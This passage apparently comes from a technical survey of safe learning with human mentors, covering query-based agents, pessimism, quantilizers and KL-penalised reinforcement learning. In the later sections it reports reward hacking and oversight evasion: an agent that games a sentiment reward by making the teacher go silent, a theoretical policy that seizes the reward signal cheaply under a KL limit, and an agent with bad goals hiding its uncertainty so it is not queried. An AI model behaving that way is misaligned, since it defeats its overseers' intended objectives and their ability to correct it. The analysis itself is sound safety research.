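Kosoy's agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the environment's transition probabilities and also how likely the mentor is to choose each action in each state. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward of every state. The mentor has to be "sane", which means that in every state the mentor

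- never takes an action that enters a trap;
- takes an optimal action with a probability above ε, where "optimal" means best for someone who plans far enough ahead.

At first the agent considers all N hypotheses equally likely. It then learns by posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling:

1. It draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities and plans to follow the optimal policy for it. After a fixed number of steps it draws again.
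2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would have some chance of taking the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it queries the mentor, who acts instead.
3. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check before each action keeps the agent out of traps. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, every action that passes the check is one the mentor might actually take, and a sane mentor never enters a trap. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the two hypotheses predict different actions by the mentor. Whichever one the agent draws, the other rules out the mentor taking the planned action, so the agent asks for help. The mentor's choice refutes the wrong hypothesis, and the agent needs no more help.

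The number of queries stays limited because each one is informative. When the agent asks about a planned action, it has drawn a hypothesis under which the mentor takes that action with a probability above ε. Under some other hypothesis, the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. Seeing what the mentor does therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by an average amount of order ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of queries is at most of order

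ln N/(ηε).

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300.

Without the threshold η, the agent would keep asking because of hypotheses that are almost certainly false. But the threshold also creates a risk that misleading observations will cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or 9% in the example. If that happens, the check no longer rules out traps. The agent therefore needs a lower threshold, and more queries, when it plans further ahead.

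### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy and multiplies it by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as an average loss per step. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), this normalised regret is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where C is an unspecified constant, A is the number of actions and t measures how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. Without the normalisation, regret grows as the 3/4 power of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The number of queries grows only as the 1/4 power, so an agent that looks ten thousand times further ahead needs about ten times as many.

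The agent can do much better than its mentor. Suppose the environment is a bandit with ten arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. A bandit has no traps, so even a mentor who chooses at random is sane for ε = 0.09. This mentor averages 0.1 per step, and so would an agent that queried at every step, but the average reward of Kosoy's agent approaches 1 as its horizon grows. It learns which actions are safe from the mentor and which of those is best from its own observations.

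The bound becomes informative only for very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, N⁶ is a million, so the expression in brackets falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds a million steps, leaving the other factors aside. With ε = 0.1, five actions and t = 9, those factors raise the threshold to about 345 million steps, even if C is only 1. Halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. The large power of N comes mainly from guaranteeing the result for each hypothesis separately. Averaging regret over the hypotheses instead replaces N⁶ with N², which lowers the threshold for ten hypotheses from a million steps to 100, again without the other factors. Ten hypotheses is very few, however, since an environment with 20 unknown yes-or-no features has about a million.

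In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) instead let the agent specify a policy and request a rollout, which shows what happens when someone follows that policy from the current state. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call active regret grows as √T, while the number of rollout steps grows only as log T. But both bounds contain a quantity γ\* that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that in the worst case this makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T.

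### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted a guarantee that holds even when actions are as bad as possible and the agent never sees the same situation twice. In their model, the agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

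Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal here. If the risks taken over a million steps add up to √T, or 1,000, the average risk per step is only 0.1%, but the chance of surviving all million steps is practically zero. Even an average risk of one in a million leaves only a 37% chance of survival. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require subconstant regret, which means the total risk added by the agent goes to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. If the total were T^(−1/4), it would be 10% for a run of ten thousand steps and about 3% for a run of a million. This total never falls during a run, but an agent that expects a longer run can be more careful from the first step.

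The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. It therefore behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so a guarantee can cover all admissible payoff functions at once.

### Too few queries

The first result is that if the agent's number of queries is sublinear in T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. A mentor may therefore be able to avoid catastrophe with certainty while the agent is almost sure to cause one. This is true even if every situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all these numbers in advance.

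The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/2 times the section's width in the middle. L is the limit on how fast risk can change. Because the coin tosses are separate, the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another, and it has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

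Suppose that L = 1, there are 20,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. It can ask in at most 5% of the sections, so it guesses wrongly on about 475,000 steps. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, but over the whole run the agent has a 0.3% chance of survival, compared with 100% for the mentor.

With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of survival no matter how often it guessed wrong. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T, which is always possible when the number of queries is sublinear in T.

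### What makes help go further

Two assumptions make it possible to avoid catastrophe with a sublinear number of queries.

The first is local generalization. If the mentor chose some action in state s′, that action must be nearly as good in a similar state s as the mentor's own choice there:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Here π is the mentor's policy, μ(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between states s and s′, each described by n numbers. Plaut and his co-authors give the example of two X-ray images, one showing a spot of 3 millimetres and the other a spot of 3.1 millimetres. If the spots are otherwise alike, they probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description of the images would have to place the two far apart.

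Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. The agent almost certainly fails in the construction with 20,000 sections, even though local generalization holds there. The other assumption is therefore that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent can learn. For example, a policy of braking whenever a sensor reading is above some cutoff is easy to learn, because each of the mentor's answers narrows the range where the cutoff can be.

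Two standard measures make "learnable" precise when there are two actions:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for the cutoff policies. For the policies in the impossibility proof it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the states one by one can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for the cutoff policies, because the adversary can keep picking a state between the highest reading known to be below the cutoff and the lowest known to be above it.

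The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or both a finite VC dimension and states that are not too concentrated. "Not too concentrated" means that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution, which stops an adversary from aiming precisely at the cutoff.

The agent needs local generalization as well as a learnable class. If any departure from the mentor's choice caused a certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible to guarantee, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread states.

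### From imitation to high reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still receive very little reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* ends with the question of whether an agent can achieve sublinear regret with sublinear queries in an MDP with traps and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues (final version 2026), proves that it can. The proof starts with the well-understood problem of predicting the mentor's actions and reaches the harder problem through three reductions, each showing that an algorithm for one problem also yields a solution to another.

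For example, let T be a million, L = 1 and n = 1, so that each state is a single number between 0 and 1. The mentor's policy comes from a class with Littlestone dimension 5. All figures leave out constants.

**Asking at random.** Suppose the agent predicts the mentor's action at every step and is then told whether it was right. Because the mentor's policy is in the class, a classical algorithm makes at most 5 mistakes, however long it runs. Now suppose the agent asks with probability k/T at each step, and the algorithm updates only on the steps where it asks. Those steps are a random sample, so each mistake among them corresponds to about T/k mistakes over the whole run. With k = T^(3/4), or about 32,000 queries, T/k is about 32 and the agent makes up to about 158 mistakes.

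**Asking in unfamiliar states.** Even one of these mistakes could be fatal, so the agent also checks whether its state is familiar. When the prediction algorithm proposes an action, the agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and saw the mentor take that action. If that state is further away than a threshold (called ε in the paper, and unrelated to Kosoy's ε), the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

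For example, suppose the mentor took action 1 at state 0.5000 and the threshold is 0.001. At state 0.5004 the agent may take action 1 without asking. If the algorithm proposes action 2 there, and the nearest state where the mentor took action 2 is 0.8, the agent asks.

By local generalization, a mistake that passes this test adds a risk of at most L times the threshold. In the example, 158 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.001 each add a total risk of at most about 0.16. In general, the bound on the total is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors, so it tends to zero as T grows.

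The test also adds queries. With a threshold of 0.001, about 1,000 well-spaced states per action cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The agent may have to ask again near a state it has already asked about if the algorithm proposed action 2 there and the mentor took action 1, because it still has no nearby precedent for action 2. These repeats can happen only when the algorithm's proposal was wrong, so their number is limited too. In the example, random queries make up most of the total.

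**Earning reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment also has a regret of at most T + 1 times its total added risk. The guarantee has to cover every environment because in a single one, an agent might stay safe by doing nothing useful. Since the agent never observes the payoffs, the payoffs in the proof can represent the chance of reaching any set of states. An agent that is safe under all of them must therefore reach every set of states about as often as its mentor does.

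To turn this into a bound on reward, Plaut and colleagues imagine the mentor choosing actions in the states that the agent visits. They then split the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret is what the mentor would earn in its own states minus what the mentor's choices would earn in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's situation has become.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's choices would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there. It measures how much worse the agent acts in the situation it is in.

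If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, all of the agent's regret is state-based.

In the example, each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001. The agent may never get back to where the mentor would have been, so this difference can last for the rest of the run and reduce expected reward by up to 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. For 158 mistakes, the state-based regret is at most 158,000, or about 0.16 per step. The action-based regret is at most 158, because a mistake can lose no more than 1 at the step where it happens.

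### The price in queries

Regret and the number of queries both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

multiplied by factors that depend on L, the policy class and the range of states the agent meets. Without those factors, the formula gives the following values for a run of a million steps.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Share of all steps | Increase in T that halves the share |
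|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

At one minute per answer, 32,000 queries would take a person about 530 hours, and 534,000 would take more than four working years. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so the theorem allows an agent that learns from images to query at almost every step, unless a much shorter description of each image satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that demonstrations collected beforehand could reduce queries considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

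The exponent is the same as in Ortner and Ryabko's result for agents whose mistakes are all recoverable, so the slow rate comes from the number of dimensions. Traps do not make it slower, provided the agent has a mentor whose policy is an acceptable standard of comparison.

The agent can also lower its added risk by making more queries. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* makes T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries, and its total added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)). For n = 1 and a million steps, again leaving out the other factors, it makes 100,000 queries and adds a risk of 1%, while the later algorithm makes 32,000 queries and adds a risk of 3%.

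The three approaches make different demands:

| Source | States | Regret | Help | What can make the bounds useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finitely many | horizon^(3/4) | horizon^(1/4) queries | a long list of hypotheses |
| Maillard and colleagues | finitely many | √T | log T rollout steps | very bad irreversible actions |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinitely many | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries | many dimensions |

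Only Kosoy's mentor-assisted agent provably approaches the optimal policy when its mentor is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues' agent imitates the mentor and ignores the rewards it receives, so it cannot discover a better policy.

Neither algorithm is ready for use. Kosoy's algorithm must update the probability of every hypothesis after every step. Plaut and colleagues' must keep a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the mentor's class. The standard bound on the size of this set is about 10³⁸ for a VC dimension of 5 and a run of a million steps.

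### Fallible and costly mentors

Both guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe at each step, the mentor has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

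Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to rare slips because it treats an action as safe if the mentor has any chance of taking it. Suppose the mentor enters a trap by accident once in a million decisions. Such a mentor does not count as sane, and the agent may deliberately take the same action at its first opportunity if the action looks rewarding. Imitating the mentor's usual choice would avoid this, but the agent could then no longer outperform a mentor who rarely acts optimally.

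The form of the help also matters. In the theorems, the mentor demonstrates what to do in the agent's present state. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tested general rules. In the video game Kangaroo, the agent learned nearly optimal policies by itself. The experimenters then advised it to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the estimated value of that action. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in this loop. But in a block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert about the situations it found difficult earned more reward and learned more steadily than one without advice.

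In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut answers the objection that human supervision is too expensive. Plaut agrees that constant supervision is impractical, because there will be too many AI systems and people react too slowly to check every action. But one person could supervise many systems if each asked for help only when unsure, and did nothing or followed a safe fallback until help arrived. Plaut accepts that even this may fail when there are too many agents per supervisor. Developers should not then use the agents for high-stakes work, but commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway. This is one reason Liaw and Plaut study agents that abstain without a mentor.

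The other objection is that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but the proposal is meant for use in training, not for catching such an agent after release. An agent that is uncertain about its own objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it learn what it should be doing. In the theorems, the rule for asking is a fixed part of the algorithm, so the agent can't choose to avoid asking, but there is no such guarantee for a large neural network that learns when to ask.

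### Recognising unfamiliar situations in practice

The familiarity test requires the agent to know exactly how far the present state is from earlier ones, though not L or the full description of each state. Errors in these distances weaken the guarantee. If the true distances in the example were 100 times as large as the agent thought, the bound on the added risk would rise from 0.16 to 16, too high to rule anything out. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

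Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard detection can be. The agent must jump over walls and gaps to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. After training, it collects the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall. Nothing in its training shows whether the goal was the coin or the wall, so it ought to ask.

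Plaut reports the newest results, by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In their version, once the agent asks for help, a mentor plays the rest of the level. They compared several rules for asking with a baseline that asks at the start of randomly chosen levels. Two very simple rules did best:

- The agent asks when the probability of its most likely action is below a threshold.
- At every step, the agent asks with the same small probability.

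Asking at random steps works because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level. With a 1% chance per step, it would ask at least once in 18% of levels that last 20 steps but in 87% of those that last 200. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not beat this baseline. Plaut suspects that moving the coin is a subtler change than such detectors are usually designed to catch.

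The success of the simple rules makes these results look less worrying than they are. In CoinRun, asking at random steps helps only because running to the wrong place does no harm. If the wall were deadly, the agent would often die before asking for help. Plaut proposes testing a deadly wall in a future experiment.

Language models seem to have some ability to recognise risky situations without special training. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 tasks that required software tools. The models could quit a task but could not ask a mentor for help. Another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

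| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in certain listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Caution therefore reduced performance very little in these tasks. However, the experiment had no comparison group of models given a safety reminder without the option to quit, so the reminder alone may explain part of the improvement.

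In the theorems, the agent learns from its mentor from the first step. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a harder case, in which the agent meets no expert during training and must decide afterwards when to hand over control. They built a benchmark, YRC-Bench, with simulated experts in various environments, for comparing rules that decide when to ask for help.

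An earlier CoinRun study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), returned control to the agent after each answer. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The experimenters based the threshold for asking on the agent's behaviour in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability was lower than in 80% of training situations, which led it to ask on about 20% of steps. Over 1,000 levels, the agent performed better with all five rules, which used action probabilities and similar measures, than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it tended to ask only after it had made a mistake, and then asked repeatedly. In CoinRun it could still turn back for the coin, but in an environment with traps its first request might come too late.

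## Is a penalty on unfamiliar actions different from a penalty on impact?

Pessimistic and deferring agents can come close to their mentors' performance, while an agent with a fixed impact penalty may lose reward at every step forever. A pessimistic agent also behaves as if something were subtracted from its reward. But this implicit penalty responds to evidence very differently from an impact penalty, so designers can't assume that the performance guarantees for pessimistic agents carry over to agents with impact penalties.

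### Fear of ruin as a penalty

If the Golden Handcuffs agent thinks a plan has probability p of leading to its worst imaginable reward, −L, forever, it values the plan at no more than 1 − (L + 1)p. It therefore acts as if the designer had subtracted (L + 1)p, the probability it assigns to ruin times the size of the loss. An impact penalty subtracts λC, where C is how much the action changes the world or the agent's options. Evidence can change p because p is a belief, but C is the action's actual effect, so learning only makes the agent's estimate of it more accurate.

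Suppose a robot with L = 99 could shorten its route by using a steep ramp. At first, it considers two possibilities equally likely: the ramp is safe, or each descent has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. Its mentor then steers it down the ramp repeatedly, and it survives each time. Each descent also scratches the floor, which counts as an impact of 0.2, and λ is 1.

| Safe descents so far | Believed chance of ruin on the next one | Implicit penalty | Impact penalty |
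|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

If the ramp raises the value of the robot's plan from 0.9 to 1, the pessimistic robot starts using the ramp after 44 safe descents. The robot with the impact penalty never uses it, because the gain of 0.1 is always smaller than the penalty.

At each step, the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward s steps later. A lemma in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* shows that if the true rewards are never negative, the expected sum of these probabilities over all time is at most s · ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the probabilities for the next reward (s = 1) add up to at most about 69 in expectation. With L = 99, the implicit penalty for the next reward therefore totals at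 most about 6,900 in expectation, however long the agent runs. An impact penalty of 0.1 per step, by contrast, totals 100,000 after a million steps and 100 million after a billion.

This is why the reward an agent loses through caution about the unfamiliar can shrink towards zero as it learns. The loss from a fixed impact penalty usually can't, because the policy that is best under the penalty still earns less reward than the best policy, even after the agent has learned everything.

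However, the lemma concerns only the policy that the agent follows. If nobody uses the ramp, its implicit penalty stays at 5 forever. The reward lost through pessimism therefore shrinks to zero relative to the mentors, who provide the evidence, but not necessarily relative to the optimal policy.

The penalty weight λ can also represent a different kind of uncertainty. Turner and colleagues suggest that it loosely expresses how much the designer doubts that the stated reward is correct. A designer could reasonably lower λ after seeing that the reward needs no more corrections, but the agent's own experience, such as watching a ramp, doesn't resolve that doubt and so gives no reason to lower λ.

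### When the mentor has set a bad precedent

The same responsiveness to evidence is a weakness when a familiar action is harmful. In a factory, for example, the mentor might sometimes pour solvent down a drain to save time, with a reward that does not include the damage to the river. If the agent has seen this many times, always followed by good rewards, its pessimism about the action is close to zero. An impact penalty that measures the pollution applies every time, however familiar the action is.

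The guaranteed protection from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ends after a single precedent followed by a positive reward. With the Golden Handcuffs agent, it takes more precedents to end the protection if L is large. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the formula in the paper implies that the agent's own policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. After that, it may cause the event any number of times. Some escalation would still count as new, since "solvent down the drain ten times in an hour" is also a simple event that may never have happened.

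The two penalties therefore restrain different actions:

| Action | Penalty on unfamiliarity | Penalty on impact |
|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | high until a mentor tries it | low |
| New and harmful | high | high once the agent has learned its effects |
| Familiar and harmless | close to zero | low |
| Familiar and harmful | close to zero | high, if the measure captures the harm |

Neither penalty makes the other unnecessary.

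### Quantilizers

Some designs limit how far an agent may depart from a trusted policy, without measuring either impact or the probability of ruin. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed one in 2015. A quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted policy's actions. The trusted policy could be a model of how likely a person is to take each action. For a fraction q, the agent

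1. ranks the actions by expected reward;
2. keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under the trusted policy;
3. chooses among these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted policy.

Let b(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. The quantilizer takes it with probability b(a)/q if it is among the best and 0 if it is not. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) Its probability P(a) is therefore never above b(a)/q. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that an action causes, the expected harm is

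Σ P(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a)h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The designer does not need to know h, because this bound holds for every possible harm. With q = 0.01, if the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

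A quantilizer gives up the difference between the reward of the best action and the average reward of the top fraction q of the trusted policy's actions. If those actions' rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 earns 0.995 on average and loses 0.005. If the trusted policy would choose the best action only once in a million choices, the same quantilizer chooses it only once in 10,000.

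### Quantilizing many times

Both the lost reward and the extra harm continue for as long as the agent runs, because q does not depend on what the agent has learned. In the example, regret against the best action grows by 0.005 per step. The bound on harm also grows. At a chance of one in 10,000 per step, it reaches one expected catastrophe over 10,000 steps, compared with 0.01 for the trusted policy.

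A further problem arises when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the trusted policy independently takes each with probability 1/1,000. Its chance of completing the sequence is one in a billion. An agent that quantilizes separately at each step may take each action with probability 1/10, so its chance could be one in a thousand, a million times higher.

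The designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize only once, over complete sequences of actions. But a sequence in the top 1% is only slightly better than a typical one, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over many steps. The following figures are for 10,000 steps with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Method | Expected total reward | Largest increase in expected harm |
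|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 5,000 | none |
| Quantilize once over whole sequences | about 5,077 | 100 times |
| Quantilize at each step | 9,950 | 100 times if harms simply add up, 100ᵏ times if they need k actions together |
| Always take the best action | 10,000 | no limit |

In this example, an agent that quantilizes once outperforms the trusted policy by an amount that grows only as √T. Its total harm stays within a fixed multiple of the trusted policy's, but its regret against the best action is almost as large as that policy's.

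MIRI acknowledges the weakness in repeated choices and adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. If a person's actions have large unseen harms offset by equally large unseen benefits, the quantilizer may multiply the harms without preserving the benefits. The bound also does little to limit common harms. If the trusted policy pours solvent down the drain in 1% of its choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it every time.

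### Charging for departures from a trusted policy

A more common method is to subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's policy π departs from the trusted policy b. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/b(a)),

and the agent maximises its reward minus τ · KL(π‖b), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. Its unit, when computed with natural logarithms, is the nat.

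In a problem with one state and reward r(a), the best policy under this penalty takes each action with probability proportional to b(a) · exp(r(a)/τ). Suppose a good action has a reward of 1 and an ordinary one 0.5, and the trusted policy takes the good action 10% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the agent takes it 94% of the time and loses about 0.03 per step compared with always taking it. With τ = 0.5, it takes the good action only 23% of the time and loses 0.38 per step. As with a fixed impact penalty, this loss persists however long the agent runs.

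Theorems on KL-regularised learning often compare the agent with the best policy for the penalised objective. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), for example, shows that the agent's shortfall on that objective is exactly τ times the expected total KL divergence between its policy and the best penalised policy. An agent can eliminate this shortfall and still lose 0.03 or 0.38 of the original reward per step.

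A KL limit also protects less than a quantilizer against rare catastrophes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could raise the same chance to 38%. KL divergence is an average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of an action and the base policy's, so it does not cap any single ratio.

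### When the trusted policy is an imitation

In practice, the designer usually has only a model that has learned to imitate the trusted policy. The main example is a language model trained to predict human text, and developers commonly use a KL penalty to keep later reinforcement learning close to such a model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail badly.

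The first difficulty is that divergence depends on its direction. Training makes the imitation assign a reasonable probability to everything the person does, but it does not force the probability of everything else to zero. Suppose a driver never crosses a double line and the imitation crosses it 1% of the time. The driver's divergence from the imitation is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes does something the driver never does.

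Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. It states that once a simple event E happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and has little KL divergence from the imitator. The proof works as follows:

1. For every model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward almost optimally.
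2. Describing the second model takes only a few more bits. The extra length Δ covers the reward function, the event E, a number that sets the target value and a small constant.
3. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can reduce the second model's relative weight.
4. After E, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least 2^(−Δ). The agent can follow that policy for the rest of its life at a total KL cost of about Δ bits.

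The same kind of model protects a pessimistic agent, which avoids causing E because the evidence cannot rule out that the environment would turn bad afterwards. Here, the evidence cannot rule out that the person would start to seek reward ruthlessly after E, and the agent exploits this possibility.

The total penalty is small because the agent incurs it only once. If Δ is 20 bits (about 14 nats) and τ = 0.1, the total penalty is 1.4, which the agent recovers in 14 steps if the new policy earns an extra 0.1 per step. This policy may be one that the person would never follow, such as taking control of the reward signal.

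More training data hardly helps. Simple events stop being new once they occur, so the next new event has to be more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another measure of distance would not necessarily be better. The paper also analyses a limit on total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities instead of their ratios. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the stated reward, even if the imitation is perfect. If the stated reward is wrong, these may be the actions the designer fears.

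### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

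The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a suitable weight. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence let the agent fit many such replies into one conversation. The agent used much of its 20 nats at the beginning to establish the pattern. The Mixtral model then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost no more nats. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but less successfully.

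The researchers used GPT-3.5 as a judge, and it rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the silences rarer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence as well as the divergence per token.

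A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The agent therefore probably diverges more from real human behaviour than from the model.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show while incurring only a small penalty, although the resulting harm was mild. It does not test the whole theorem, because the silent policy was simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

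### A pessimistic imitation

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. The imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give action 1 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and action 2 probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The pessimistic probabilities are then 0 and 0.5. These add up to only 0.5, so the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability of 0.5.

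If the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the true one. Any policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second, and the agent cannot take any action that the person would never take. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, if the designer makes the set large enough given the true model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

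The number of requests is limited too. An earlier theorem on the imitator alone shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total over all time. The expected number of requests in T steps therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3). If the total is 1, the expected number in a million steps is at most 10,000.

No experiment has tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues mention replacing the set of models with several neural networks, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

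*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* later gave a similar guarantee without a KL limit. If short programs describe the mentors, then taking an action that no mentor would ever take is a simple event, so a large enough L prevents the agent from ever doing so.

### What a theorem for impact penalties would need

An impact penalty could have a comparable guarantee if the agent learned with a mentor's help. Let N be the agent's regret against the mentor on the penalised reward. Rearranging the definition gives

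regret against the mentor on the original reward = N + λ · (mentor's total impact − agent's total impact).

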